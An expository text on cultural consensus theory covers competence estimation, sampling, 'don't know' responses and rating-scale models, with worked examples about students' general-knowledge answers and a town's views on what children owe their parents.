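Reversing the scoring can have the same effect. If a researcher reverses ten of twenty good items that all average 6 on a scale from 1 to 7, the averages of those ten become 2, and the correlation is .80 again. The researcher can still correctly claim that most members hold these values, because they do agree that all twenty are good, but would be mistaken to conclude from this correlation that the group has shared priorities.

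Van Oudenhoven and colleagues had students in 14 nations sort 15 virtues, including respect, justice, wisdom, courage and love, into five columns from least to most important. Each column had to hold exactly three virtues, so every student's average rating was the same. If the students had been asked whether each virtue was important, most would presumably have said yes to nearly all of them, and the nations would have seemed to share one set of values. If two students sorted the virtues at random, their rankings would correlate at zero on average, so agreement above that level has to come from something like shared priorities.

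A forced ranking loses information too. A student who thought all 15 virtues vital and one who cared little for any of them could fill in the columns identically, and someone who sees no difference between hope and faith may have to invent one. Researchers can therefore use rankings to test whether members rank a value alike, but they need a separate question to test whether members hold the value at all.

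Trade-off questions set one thing people want against another, as in "Should a daughter turn down a promotion in another city if her father needs help at home?" By varying the sacrifice, from a free weekend to a whole career, the researcher can get both yes and no answers without adding questions about cruelty. Questions at the extremes will still be too easy, since almost anyone anywhere would give up an occasional weekend. Asking people from another town the same questions would give the kind of comparison that Schwartz and Bardi recommended.

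### Separate answers and missing ones

The formal model also requires people to answer independently of one another. Townspeople who learned their views from the same grandparents and priests don't violate this, because that is how they came to share them. A husband does violate it if he listens to his wife's answers before giving his own, as do neighbours who fill in the form together. Their mistakes then match too, which makes both people look knowledgeable in the analysis. According to Romney and colleagues, when informants answer independently, their raw answers correlate, but the correlation nearly disappears once each answer is scored as right or wrong by the group's standard. A group discussion can be a good way to find items, but it can't replace separate interviews.

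Some people will skip a question or say that they don't know. The formal model has no "don't know" answer alongside "yes" and "no", because it assumes that informants who don't know the group's answer will guess. If the researcher codes "don't know" as a third answer, two people who have no idea will count as agreeing, and "don't know" could even come out as what the group believes. Weller's guide describes the usual solution, which is to flip a coin and enter the result in place of the informant's missing guess.

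Replacing a few "don't know" answers with coin flips does little harm. Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder (2014), in *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes*, point out that ethnographic studies usually have few such answers but social surveys can have a great many, and they consider it questionable to replace that many with coin flips. Marking "don't know" as wrong is no better, because it confuses people who lack information with people who have false information, and it rewards those who are more willing to guess. Dropping the answers as missing data is no better either, because people don't say "don't know" at random, so the sample becomes skewed. Oravecz and colleagues instead extended the model to allow "don't know" as a response and to account for each person's willingness to guess.

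Survey researchers also disagree about whether to offer a "don't know" option when they ask about attitudes. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien describe earlier research as arguing that the option shrinks the sample without improving the answers, but they contend that it can have important effects. One reason to record "don't know" answers is that they help predict how confident the other respondents are. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* covers 161 questions from 11 surveys, and the share of people who said "don't know" explained about half of the variation in the others' average confidence in their answers. A researcher should therefore report that share for each question before replacing any "don't know" answers. This matters more when questions ask for people's own views, because someone who says "I don't know whether she should give up her job" may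 be torn, and replacing his answer with a coin flip gives him an opinion he doesn't have.

### How many people it takes to find the group's answer

Anthropologists often work with a couple of dozen informants, which looks reckless to anyone used to opinion polls. Whether it is depends on what they are trying to find out. If the group has one set of answers and each informant knows a good part of it, a few people are enough to recover it. The number depends on average competence, which for rankings and ratings means the correlation between a person's answers and the group's:

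| Average competence | Rankings or ratings: people needed for a .95 correlation with the group's true answers | True-false questions: people needed to classify 95% of them at .99 confidence |
|---|---|---|
| .5 | 28 | 23 |
| .6 | 17 | 14 |
| .7 | 10 | 9 |

The figures for rankings and ratings come from the formula for the reliability of D'Andrade's students. If average competence is .5, two people's answers correlate at about .25. The average of 28 people's answers then has a reliability of 28 × .25 / (1 + 27 × .25), or .90. Its expected correlation with the true answers is the square root of that, .95.

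Romney and colleagues derived the true-false column from the formal model. A question counts as classified when the yes or no chosen as its answer has at least the stated probability of being right. For 23 people with an average competence of .5, this takes a majority of at least 14 to 9, which the model predicts for about 95% of the questions. Some of the rest will stay undecided, and fewer than 1% of all the questions will get the wrong answer.

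Romney and colleagues acknowledged that these numbers were small compared with the 300 to 1,000 people that textbooks on psychological testing recommended. They argued that small samples were enough because the theory makes strict assumptions, they were studying topics on which people agree closely, and they wanted only the one correct answer to each question. They called the table a rough guide that should not be taken too literally. They also left out competence below .5, because the assumptions probably fail once the average correlation between informants drops much below .3. The .5 row is therefore near the limit of where the method applies. It is still the sensible row to use when planning a study of values, because nobody knows the level of agreement in advance. If competence turns out to be lower, the assumptions may not hold, and adding respondents may not fix that.

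### How many people it takes to estimate a share

None of these numbers measures how many people in the town hold a value. Suppose 23 people answer whether a daughter should give up her job to nurse her father, and they split 14 to 9 in favor of yes. If the question has one correct answer, the nine guessed wrong, and the researcher can be about 99% sure that the group's answer is yes. If it is a matter of opinion, the nine may disagree, and the researcher has learned that about 61% of the town says yes, give or take 20 points.

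To estimate a share to within 5 points at 95% confidence, she needs

n = 1.96² × .5 × .5 / .05² = 384.2

or 385 people, chosen at random. (The two factors of .5 stand for an even split, which needs the largest sample.)

Unanimity doesn't get round this. Suppose 28 people chosen at random all say that children should look after their parents. If 10% of the town disagreed, the chance of missing every one of the dissenters would be

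.9²⁸ = .052

or slightly more than one in twenty. So even a perfect result from 28 people is compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 10% of the town dissenting. In a town of 50,000 people that is 5,000 dissenters. It is the same calculation as the one for the interviews, where 14 people would probably turn up a view that one in five would mention.

All of this depends on random sampling. No formula can give a margin of error for a convenience sample, because the people who were hard to reach may think differently from those who were easy to reach. Yet convenience samples are the norm. Zhao (2020), in *Sample representation in the social sciences*, notes that most social science samples consist of undergraduates at European and American institutions, and that decades of complaints have changed little. Random sampling is the accepted ideal because it keeps researchers from building their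 own bias into the sample, but Zhao thinks it runs into many difficulties in practice and argues for relying on explicit models instead. The sample-size tables for consensus analysis already rely on a model. They replace the random draw with the assumption that everyone is answering from the same set of answers, so they can be trusted only as far as that assumption holds.

A small sample should include the people most likely to disagree with the rest. Handwerker and Wozniak (1997), in *Sampling strategies for the collection of cultural data*, held that differences in cultural data should reflect differences in life experience. In a study of a town's views on children's duties to their parents, that would mean choosing some people who have nursed a parent and some who moved away, eldest sons and youngest daughters, and old people who now live in a care home. The researcher still can't use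 such a sample to estimate what share of the town holds a view, but is much more likely to find any disagreement.

Claims about nations often rest on convenience samples. Van Oudenhoven and colleagues recruited most of their students during lecture breaks or in recreational areas on campus. The Malaysian sample was 78% men and the French one 84% women, and the German students were on average ten years older than the Czech ones, so differences between nations could partly reflect sex or age. Their conclusion that honesty is a relatively universal virtue also needs care. Honesty made the top ten everywhere, but 71% of the German students named it and only 6% of the Indian ones, since nine students out of 152 were enough for a place on the Indian list. Students who didn't name honesty weren't rejecting it. The study is reasonable evidence about what came to mind for students on those campuses.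 A claim about what Indians or Germans value would require a random sample of each population, including the large majority who are not at university.

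## Estimating each person's competence and the group's answers

In the formal model of 1986, a person either knows the group's answer to a question and gives it, or doesn't know it and guesses. If that assumption is right, a researcher can work out how much each person knows, and what the group's answers are, from only a table of who said what.

### From one answer to a pair of answers

Romney and colleagues derived the model from three assumptions:

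- Common truth. Each question has one correct answer, which is the same for every informant.
- Local independence. Given the correct answers, one person's response to a question tells the researcher nothing further about anyone else's response, or about that person's responses to other questions.
- Items of equal difficulty. Each informant has a single competence, D, which is the probability of knowing the answer to any question in the set. It lies between 0 and 1.

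For the derivation, they also assumed that people who guess have no favourite answer, so someone guessing on a question with L options chooses each with probability 1/L.

An informant can therefore be right in two ways. With probability D she knows the answer. With probability 1 − D she doesn't, and then she still has a 1/L chance of guessing it:

P(correct) = D + (1 − D)/L

Someone with a competence of .7 who takes a test with five options per question should know 70% of the answers and guess another 6% correctly (.3 × 1/5), for a total of 76%.

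A teacher who has the answers can run this formula backwards. If T is the proportion of questions a student got right, the estimate of competence is

D = (LT − 1)/(L − 1)

On a true-false test, a student who gets 36 of 40 questions right has T = .9 and an estimated competence of .8. Testing agencies routinely correct scores for guessing in this way. An anthropologist doesn't have the correct answers, so she can't calculate T. But she can count how often two people gave the same answer, which the model also predicts.

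Two informants, i and j, can match in three ways:

- Both know the answer. This has probability DiDj.
- One knows it and the other guesses it correctly. This has probability Di(1 − Dj)/L + Dj(1 − Di)/L.
- Neither knows it and both guess the same option, right or wrong. This has probability (1 − Di)(1 − Dj)/L.

Adding these up and simplifying gives

P(match) = DiDj + (1 − DiDj)/L

The result holds because either both people know the answer and must match, or at least one of them is guessing, and a random guess matches the other person's answer with probability 1/L.

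The correct answers appear nowhere in this equation. If M is the proportion of questions on which the two people matched, the researcher can put it in place of P(match) and solve for the product of their competences:

DiDj = (LM − 1)/(L − 1)

For true-false questions, the corrected figure is 2M − 1. It is 0 for two people who match on half the questions, as two people tossing coins would, and 1 for two who always match.

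On a true-false test, the correction for guessing counts each extra match double, which also doubles the random error in the count. Romney and colleagues gave the same test with blanks to fill in, where two people will hardly ever guess the same answer by chance. They found that one fill-in question added about as much to test-retest reliability as five true-false questions. Boster's question about the manioc plants, "What kind is this?", was also open-ended, but few questions about values can take that form.

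### Why three people are enough

One pair of people isn't enough to find anyone's competence. A corrected figure of .40 could come from one person at .8 and another at .5, or from two people at about .63. A third person adds one unknown competence but two more pairs, which makes three equations for three unknowns.

Suppose the corrected figures for three people are .40 for the first and second, .24 for the first and third, and .15 for the second and third. Multiplying the two figures that involve the first person, and dividing by the one that doesn't, cancels everyone else:

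D1² = (.40 × .24)/.15 = .64

So, without knowing any of the answers, the researcher can estimate the first person's competence as .8, the second's as .40/.8 = .5, and the third's as .24/.8 = .3.

Competences of −.8, −.5 and −.3 are also a solution, because they have the same products. In *Test Theory Without an Answer Key*, Batchelder and Romney (1988) showed that, in the general version of the model, reversing every answer and turning every informant from reliably right to reliably wrong fits the data equally well. They chose the solution in which most informants do better than chance. That assumption is obviously sensible for manioc or general knowledge, but the researcher can't learn it from the data.

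With more people, the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of unknowns. N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so four people give 6 equations and 41 people give 820. Batchelder and Romney remark that psychologists had long ago tried comparing test-takers with one another and concluded that they could learn little from it. Those psychologists used answers already scored as right or wrong. The information is in the raw answers, because two people who know the same things give the same answers.

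### Four students and forty questions

Romney and colleagues tried the method on questions whose answers they could look up. They gave 40 true-false statements of general knowledge, such as "The capital of Hungary is Budapest", to 41 students in the student union at the University of California, Irvine. Nineteen of the statements were true and 21 were false. To show each step of the method, they used four of the students (numbers 2, 5, 9 and 29), two who knew a lot and two who knew little.

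| Students | Matches out of 40 | Corrected for guessing | Product of the competences finally estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 27 | .35 | .32 |
| 2 and 9 | 25 | .25 | .27 |
| 2 and 29 | 22 | .10 | .04 |
| 5 and 9 | 34 | .70 | .68 |
| 5 and 29 | 21 | .05 | .11 |
| 9 and 29 | 23 | .15 | .09 |

Real data never fit all the equations exactly. The method for three people estimates student 2's competence as .35 when the other two are students 5 and 9, .41 when they are students 9 and 29, and .84 when they are students 5 and 29. The last estimate is so much higher because it comes from dividing by .05, the corrected figure for students 5 and 29, who matched on 21 questions. If they had matched on 22, the estimate would have been .59.

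The researcher therefore needs the set of competences that comes closest to satisfying all the equations at once. Romney and colleagues found it with the minimum residual method, a form of factor analysis. The method starts from a table with a row and a column for each person, and the corrected agreement of each pair in the cells. It looks for one number per person so that the product of any two people's numbers is close to the figure in their cell. It chooses the numbers that minimize the sum of the squared differences, or residuals, between the products and the figures. The method ignores the diagonal of the table, which compares each person with himself, because everyone agrees with himself perfectly whatever he knows. Researchers usually use factor analysis to discover hidden traits, but Batchelder and Romney say that here it is "just a trick" for solving the equations.

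The four students' estimated competences are .36, .90, .76 and .12. As the last column of the table shows, the strong pairs fit closely, and the three pairs that include student 29 are each off by about .06, little more than one match in 40.

| Student | Competence from the four students' matches | From all 41 students' matches | From the actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .36 | .33 | .35 |
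| 5 | .90 | .78 | .80 |
| 9 | .76 | .74 | .80 |
| 29 | .12 | .18 | .25 |

The four students' matches clearly separate the two strong students from the two weak ones. They also wrongly suggest that student 5 knew more than student 9, when both got 36 answers right. Using all 41 students brings the estimates for students 5 and 29 closer to the truth and moves the other two estimates very slightly further from it.

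### From competences to answers

After estimating how much each person knows, the researcher can estimate the group's answers by giving more weight to people who know more. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, determines the weights.

Take two informants with competences of .8 and .2 and one true-false question. By the first formula, their chances of answering correctly are .9 and .6. Before hearing from them, the researcher considers "true" and "false" equally likely. Then both say "true". If the answer really is true, the probability of this is .9 × .6 = .54. If it is false, both must be wrong, which has probability .1 × .4 = .04. So

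P(true, given that both say "true") = (.54 × .5)/(.54 × .5 + .04 × .5) = .931

If the better-informed person says "true" and the other says "false", the two probabilities are .36 and .06, and the chance that the answer is true is .857. The first person's answer alone would have made the researcher 90% sure, and the second person's answer raises or lowers that by only a few points.

This calculation is easier to extend with odds. On a true-false question, an informant is (1 + D)/(1 − D) times as likely to be right as wrong, which is 9 times for a competence of .8 and 1.5 times for a competence of .2. The researcher multiplies the figures for people who gave one answer and divides by the figures for people who gave the other. If both people say "true", the odds that the answer is true are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, which is the same probability of .931 as before.

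This rule gives the most competent informants much more weight than the others. In logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, a person with a competence of .9 has nearly fifteen times the weight of a person with a competence of .1, and a person with a competence of 0 has no weight. If everyone has the same competence, the rule picks the answer that the most people gave.

For the four students, Romney and colleagues used competences of .37, .91, .77 and .13, which differ slightly from the earlier figures. The corresponding odds are about 2.2 for student 2, 21 for student 5, 7.5 for student 9 and 1.3 for student 29. When all four answered "true", as they did for eight statements, the odds were 440 to 1 in favour of "true". The method got 37 of the 40 answers right, including all 28 for which it gave a probability of at least .99.

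Romney and colleagues call it remarkable that four students, two of them rather bad, could do this. Their published table of answers shows that a simple majority vote would have been right on all 30 questions where at least three of the four agreed. The other ten questions were two-to-two ties, which a vote can't settle. The weighting got seven of these right, while tossing a coin would be expected to get five.

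Student 5's answers largely determined the estimated answers, which matched them on 39 of the 40 questions. On the remaining question, only student 5 thought the statement was true. The odds for student 5 and for the other three combined were both about 21, so the estimated probability that the statement was true was .4999. The method therefore classified it as false, which was correct. This gave the four students together one more correct answer than the best of them had alone. It is more impressive that the method identified an excellent informant without using the correct answers, though it could not detect that student 9 was just as good.

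The probabilities were also slightly too high. Over the 40 questions, they imply fewer than two mistakes, but there were three. One of the three came from a set of answers to which the method gave a probability of .983. The difference is too small to prove anything, but it is to be expected because the calculation treats the estimated competences as exact, and four people's answers to 40 questions aren't enough to estimate them that precisely.

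### What known answers can check

When Romney and colleagues analysed all 41 students, the competences they estimated from matches correlated at .93 with the competences they calculated from the actual answers. The estimated competences averaged .54 and the calculated ones .49. In similar checks on two university examinations, they reported correlations of .978 for 60 students taking a final in the history of psychology and .89 for 35 students taking a midterm in the psychology of humour.

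Both sets of estimates come from the same answers, so a student who made lucky guesses will score high on both. The correlations therefore show that matches between students' answers can replace an answer key in scoring a test, but not how well 40 questions measure what a student knows.

The estimated answers for the 41 students were right for every statement but one, which gave Burton as the surname of the actor who played Spartacus. The actor was Kirk Douglas, but most of the students thought the statement was true, perhaps because Richard Burton had starred in other films about ancient Rome. Romney and colleagues say that nobody can guard against such errors completely. They also say that the probabilities for the 41 students were too close to 0 or 1 to be interesting, so the method presumably gave its wrong answer a probability close to 1.

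Bad luck can't explain the mistake. A competence of .54 implies a .77 chance of being right, and if 41 people each have that chance, the majority answer should be wrong on fewer than one question in 10,000. The model assumes that people who don't know an answer guess at random, but the students who didn't know this one shared a misleading reason to say "true". Adding more students of the same kind would have raised the probability the method assigned to the wrong answer.

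The general-knowledge test also doesn't show whether a competence estimate responds only to what people know. Aßfalg and Erdfelder (2011), in *CAML*, tested this by changing what people knew. They showed 32 students in Mannheim a list of words, for either half a second or four seconds each, and then asked them which words in a longer list were old and which were new. They also varied the share of old words in the test, which should affect how readily people guess "old" but not how much they remember. They estimated everything from the students' answers alone, in four groups of eight.

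Students who had seen each word for longer got higher competence estimates, while the share of old words made no significant difference. The estimates correlated at .96 with those calculated from the true answers. The method correctly identified 96.25% of the words as old or new, compared with 92.25% for a majority vote. The weighting therefore helped in groups that mixed well-informed and badly informed people, though a majority vote was already right about most words.

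Aßfalg and Erdfelder's program uses maximum likelihood rather than factor analysis. It finds the values under which the observed answers would have been most probable, and it allows each person a different tendency to guess "yes". Aßfalg and Erdfelder criticise factor analysis on three grounds: it uses only comparisons between pairs of people, so it misses patterns that involve three or more; it assumes that people who guess have no favourite answer, and offers no way to test this; and it has only a loose standard for deciding whether the model fits.

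The choice of method may matter less than this suggests, at least when the data fit the model. Batchelder and Romney randomly split 40 of the Irvine students into ten groups of four and estimated the answers with both methods. The methods gave different results for 14 of the 400 answers. Nine of those 14 came from one of the two groups that didn't fit the model well.

### Why values have no answer key

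These studies are good evidence that the method can find both the answers and the people who know them, provided that each question has one answer and people know some of the answers and guess the rest. Success with questions about capital cities doesn't show that questions about ageing parents meet these assumptions.

Suppose the researcher's analysis gives "yes" as the town's answer to "Should a daughter give up her job to nurse her father?" To mark this right or wrong, as Romney and colleagues marked the Spartacus answer, she would need to know the town's real answer from some other source. An elder's verdict is only one more informant's opinion. The law may not match what anyone in the town thinks, and a count of what most people say would only repeat the data the analysis started from. If the whole town shared a mistake about its own values, like the one about Spartacus, the results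 would not reveal it.

Answers to community-view questions come closest to being checkable. If the researcher asks whether most people in the town privately approve of care homes, she can ask the same people for their own views and compare. Such a comparison revealed a widespread error among the Riyadh men. But the comparison tests how well the townspeople know one another's opinions, not whether the analysis is right about what they expect of a daughter.

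Researchers can check competence scores indirectly. In a Mexican town, Linda Garro found that older women and curers agreed more about diseases than younger women and people who weren't curers, as one would expect if agreement reflects knowledge. For values, the best example is the study of child discipline, in which closeness to the group's standard helped predict whether families used corporal punishment. Both findings suggest that the scores measure something real about people. They are much weaker evidence that any particular consensus answer is right, since a score can predict behaviour well even if a few of the answers behind it are wrong.

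Romney and colleagues claimed no more than "a certain amount of validity" in the areas they had tested, and described their examinations as limited to objective questions in a classroom. Batchelder and Romney set a clearer limit, pointing to latent structure analysis for subjective questions that have no single set of answers. Sociologists and pollsters use that method to sort people into groups with different opinions. Batchelder and Romney also proved that the general version of their own model is mathematically the same as the simplest form of latent structure analysis, with the roles of people and questions swapped. Instead of sorting people into two groups, their model treats everyone as one group and sorts the questions into those whose answer is yes and those whose answer is no.

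When a town is split over what a daughter owes her father, the formal model can describe the split only as some people knowing the answer and others not knowing it. The model can still give very high odds to one answer. In the earlier example of a 14 to 9 split, each of the 23 people has a competence of .5 and so is three times as likely to be right as wrong. Yes has five more votes than no, so the odds in favour of yes are 3⁵, or 243 to 1.

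Weighting people's answers by competence raises a concern when the questions are about values. It brings the result of a factual test closer to the truth by giving the best-informed people more weight, but with a list of duties it favours the people closest to the centre of opinion. A dissenter who disagrees with most people about most of the duties will have little influence even on the few questions where the town is evenly divided. A researcher can easily see how much this matters by comparing the weighted answers with a plain count.

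### Rankings and ratings

The formal model needs questions with separate options, such as true and false, and assumes that a person either knows the answer or guesses among the options with equal probability. This assumption doesn't fit the many studies of values that ask people to rank duties or rate them from 1 to 7. For such data, researchers often use an informal model, which *Recent Applications of Cultural Consensus Theory* (Romney, Batchelder and Weller, 1987) presented a year after the formal one.

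It keeps the central idea and drops the guessing. The researcher correlates each pair of people's ratings across all the items. If two people resemble each other only because both have picked up the same shared pattern, the correlation between them should equal the product of their correlations with that pattern:

rij = DiDj

These are the same equations as before, without the correction for guessing, so the researcher can solve them in the same way. If three people's ratings of the duties correlate at .72, .54 and .48, then their correlations with the shared pattern are .9, .8 and .6. With more people, factor analysis again finds the values that best fit all the correlations. Each person's competence score is their loading on the first factor, which measures how strongly their answers follow the main pattern of agreement. To estimate the consensus answers, the researcher puts everyone's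 ratings on a common scale and averages them, giving more weight to people with higher loadings.

A loading of .8 means that someone's ratings go up and down largely as the group's do, whereas a competence of .8 in the formal model means that she knows 80% of the answers. Her loading can be low because she has different priorities, answered carelessly, or has no strong views about the matter, and the analysis doesn't distinguish these causes. The loading can be negative if she tends to rate highest what the others rate lowest.

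The informal model does not describe how a person arrives at an answer, so Bayes' theorem cannot be applied to it. It gives an average rating for each duty but no probability that the rating is right. Later models for ordered categories and continuous scales do describe how people answer, which makes it possible to calculate such probabilities.

### How much of a competence score is luck

Romney and colleagues recommended using competence scores to pick out the best informants in each area of a culture and to compare subgroups. A researcher studying values might use them to see whether older people are closer to the town's consensus than younger ones, or to identify dissenters. These uses assume that people with different scores really differ in competence.

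*Competence, Agreement, and Luck* (Hruschka and Maupin, 2013) credits Weller with showing that the model assigns people different competences, sometimes very different ones, even when their true competences are all the same. This happens because the model estimates competence from a limited number of questions. Two people who each know half the answers won't know the same half, and one will have more luck guessing the rest.

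Simulations that Batchelder and Romney ran for another purpose show how large the effect is. Each simulated group had ten informants who answered 50 true-false questions, and there were 100 groups for each combination of competences. In some combinations, all ten informants had the same competence. When it was .5, the average estimate was correct to within .01, but the individual estimates had a standard deviation of about .15. In a typical group of ten such people, the highest estimate would be about .7 and the lowest about .3. When everyone's competence was .9, the standard deviation fell to .06, because people who know nearly all the answers rarely have to guess.

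Hardly any of this comes from not having the answers. If the researcher did have them, scores from M true-false questions would still vary by chance with a standard deviation of

√((1 − D²)/M)

which is .12 for a competence of .5 and 50 questions. The same formula gives a rough idea of how much luck there was in the Irvine test. With 40 questions and an average competence of about .5, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about .14. The students' scores, calculated from the true answers, had a standard deviation of .19. In terms of variance (.14² against .19²), about half of the differences between the students were luck.

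Hruschka and Maupin devised a test of whether competence scores vary more than they would by chance if everyone had the same competence. They published tables of cutoffs for different kinds of data sets, so researchers can check whether their data justify studying individual differences. A data set can fail this test and still contain a consensus, because the test concerns differences between people, not the answers they share. Failing it also doesn't prove that everyone is equally competent, since real differences may be too small for the questionnaire to detect.

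Comparing the average scores of two large groups, such as the old and the young, is safer than comparing two people, because much of the luck in individual scores cancels out. Singling out individuals is the riskiest use, particularly with a short questionnaire. With 20 questions and a competence of .5, chance alone gives a person's score a standard deviation of about .19. A man who scores .3 in a town where the average is .5 may disagree with his neighbours about what children owe their parents, or he may be as competent as they are and have guessed badly on a couple of questions.

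## Analysing rating scales and habits of answering

Most surveys of values ask for graded answers, which don't fit the formal model of 1986. A researcher could treat each step of the scale as a separate option, as in a multiple-choice test, but then a rating of 9 is as different from a 10 as it is from a 1. She could instead correlate people's ratings, as in the informal model, which takes the order of the steps into account but loses other information.

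Suppose three townspeople rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly a grown child ought to do five things for a parent:

| Duty | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone every week | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Help with the shopping | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Nurse the parent through an illness | 10 | 3 | 9 |
| Pay for repairs to the house | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Take the parent in | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Each pair's ratings correlate at 1. Yet Ana seems to think that all five are strong duties and Ben that children owe their parents very little, while Carla cares a great deal about nursing and not at all about phoning. Calculating a correlation subtracts each person's average from their ratings and divides by their spread, so the result leaves out how high the ratings are and how far apart they lie. Treating the ratings as categories gives the opposite result. Ana and Ben never choose the same number, so they appear to agree less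 than two people choosing at random, who would match on one item in ten.

The correlation shows that the three rank the duties alike, but not whether any of them holds the value. Averaging can't show this either, because the averages for Ana and Ben run from 4.5 to 6.5, which suggests a moderate sense of duty that neither has.

Correlations and averages also treat the steps of a rating scale as equally far apart, although the step from 9 to 10 may mean more to a respondent than the step from 4 to 5. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) say that averaging several rating questions doesn't solve this problem, although researchers often do it in the hope that it will. Bürkner and Vuorre recommend ordinal models, which rely only on the order of the steps.

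Ana and Ben may disagree about what children owe their parents, or they may hold much the same view but use the rating scale differently. In the same way, two teachers can agree on how good some essays are while one marks more strictly than the other. Later consensus models estimate these habits along with the group's answers.

### Yes-sayers, hard questions and "don't know"

The simplest habit to model is a tendency to say yes. The general version of the formal model for yes-or-no questions gives each person a guessing bias, g, which is the probability of guessing yes when they don't know:

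P(yes, when the group's answer is yes) = D + (1 − D)g

P(yes, when the group's answer is no) = (1 − D)g

A woman with a competence of .5 who guesses yes 80% of the time will say yes to 90% of the questions whose answer is yes and to 40% of those whose answer is no. She is therefore only 2.25 times as likely to say yes when it is the right answer as when it is wrong, but six times as likely to say no when it is right as when it is wrong (.6 against .1). For someone equally competent with no bias, both figures are 3. The model therefore gives more weight to a no from a habitual yes-sayer, which is sensible for questions about duties, where people may agree with everything just to be polite.

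Some questions are also harder than others. Instead of one competence for all questions, later models give each person an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, δ. The chance that person i knows the answer to question k is

Dik = 1/(1 + e^−(θi − δk))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is .5. It rises to .73 if ability is one unit higher, and falls to .12 if ability is two units lower. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty would not change these chances, so researchers usually fix the average difficulty at zero.

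To these, Oravecz and colleagues added willingness to guess, b. In their model, someone who doesn't know the answer guesses with probability b and otherwise says "don't know", so

P(don't know) = (1 − D)(1 − b)

The probability of a "don't know" response is the same whether the group's answer is yes or no. A "don't know" is therefore evidence that the person lacks the answer or that the question is hard, but it isn't evidence for either answer.

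They applied the model to 12 science questions that 916 people answered in the 2010 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. More than 17% of the responses were "don't know". The model's estimated answers matched the scientists' on all 12 questions. If "don't know" had been counted as wrong, most people would have been wrong on five of them, including whether humans developed from animals. But the majority of true-or-false responses also matched the scientists' answers on all 12, so the model did not improve the answers.

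The model was more useful for comparing people. Men and younger respondents guessed more readily when unsure, which would have raised their scores on an ordinary test. Women still knew somewhat less about these topics after the model adjusted for guessing. The model also separated easy questions from hard ones. It estimated that a respondent of average ability had about an 82% chance of knowing that the centre of the Earth is hot and about a 6% chance of knowing that the universe began with a huge explosion.

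These parameters are harder to interpret for values. A question about a daughter's duties may get a high difficulty because few people know the town's view, or because the town doesn't have one. The model also treats people who are torn over a question as if they didn't know the answer.

### Personal scales

Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014), in *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses*, modelled answers on a continuous scale, such as a slider that runs from 0 to 1. They first convert each answer x to its log odds, log(x/(1 − x)), which gives a scale without ends. On that scale, each item has a consensus position, and each person perceives it with some error. The person's answer is then

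answer = a × (consensus position + error) + b

The shift, b, moves all of someone's answers up or down. The stretch, a, spreads them out or draws them together.

Their example is the danger from radioactivity in fish caught in the Pacific after the Fukushima disaster. Suppose three kinds of fish have consensus values of .1, .3 and .8. A nervous respondent with a shift of 1.5 and a stretch of .75 would typically answer about .46, .70 and .93. He overestimates the danger of all three and sees less difference between them, but he ranks them correctly, and the model can recover the group's values from answers like his if there are enough other respondents to compare him with.

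Two of the same researchers developed a version for ratings with a fixed number of steps, called the latent truth rater model. van den Bergh, Bogaerts and colleagues (2020), in *Cultural Consensus Theory for the evaluation of patients’ mental health scores*, adapted it for forensic psychiatric hospitals, where staff rate patients on matters such as hostility. Staff at one hospital thought that clinicians gave more lenient ratings than psychiatrists did, but the usual practice was to average the ratings as if everyone used the scale in the same way. The model has four parts:

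- Consensus position. The group places item k at a point Tk on an underlying scale that nobody observes.
- Personal error. Person i's impression of the item is Yik = Tk + εik. The errors are larger for difficult items and smaller for competent people.
- Thresholds. For a scale with C steps, C − 1 thresholds, γ1 to γC−1, divide the underlying scale into C stretches. A person gives the rating for the stretch in which the impression falls.
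- Personal bias. Each person has their own version of the thresholds, aiγc + bi. A higher b means that they require more before giving any particular rating, and a higher a means that their thresholds are further apart.

On a five-step scale, van den Bergh and colleagues start from thresholds of about −1.39, −.41, .41 and 1.39. Suppose the group places "nurse the parent through an illness" at 1 and errors have the standard spread. A person with no bias gives the top rating with probability .40 and the bottom rating with probability .08. If someone else has the same impression of the duty but all their thresholds are one unit higher, they are equally likely to give any of the five ratings.

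The stretch has a different effect. For a duty at 0, someone with no bias is again equally likely to give any rating. Doubling the distance between the thresholds raises the chance of the middle rating from .20 to .38 and lowers the chance of each extreme from .20 to .06. (In the continuous model, a larger stretch applies to the answers themselves and so pushes them towards the ends.)

These models estimate a person's habits only relative to other people's. If everyone in town rates every duty highly out of politeness, their answers will look the same as if they all thought the duties were strong. Anders and colleagues deal with this by fixing the average shift at zero and the typical stretch at 1. Thresholds are hard to estimate when nobody uses some of the steps, which is common for values that everyone approves of. Van den Bergh and colleagues therefore describe each person's thresholds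 with the two numbers a and b.

When Anders and colleagues simulated three groups of 20 people answering 30 items, the estimated consensus positions and personal biases correlated with the true values at .94 to .99. The correlations were .92 for people's error and .84 for item difficulty. These results are encouraging for such small groups, but the simulated people followed the model exactly, and real respondents may not.

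A more basic problem with using these models for values is that a shift in someone's ratings may reflect a real difference in opinion rather than a habit of answering. Everyone who judges the fish or the patient is judging the same thing, so a consistently lenient rater is biased. The same is true of community-view questions, since all the respondents are describing one town. But on own-view questions, Ben may give low ratings because he thinks children owe their parents very little. Because his ratings rise and fall exactly as Ana's do, the model could treat him as a competent member of the consensus who rates strictly, and the results would not show that he is the town's one real dissenter.

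To look for evidence about this, the researcher can ask Ben to rate unrelated things. If he also gives low numbers to his favourite foods, he probably uses the scale strictly. If he gives low numbers only to the duties, he probably means it. In either case, she should report the original ratings next to the adjusted ones. She could also let people mark a range instead of a point, which might suit those who are torn. *The interval consensus model* (2025) extends consensus theory to such answers.

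### How to read the uncertainty

These models have several unknowns for every person and every question, which researchers usually estimate together using Bayesian methods. They begin with a prior distribution for each unknown, normally a wide one that favours no particular value, and combine it with the probability of the observed answers. A computer then draws thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the model, the priors and the answers.

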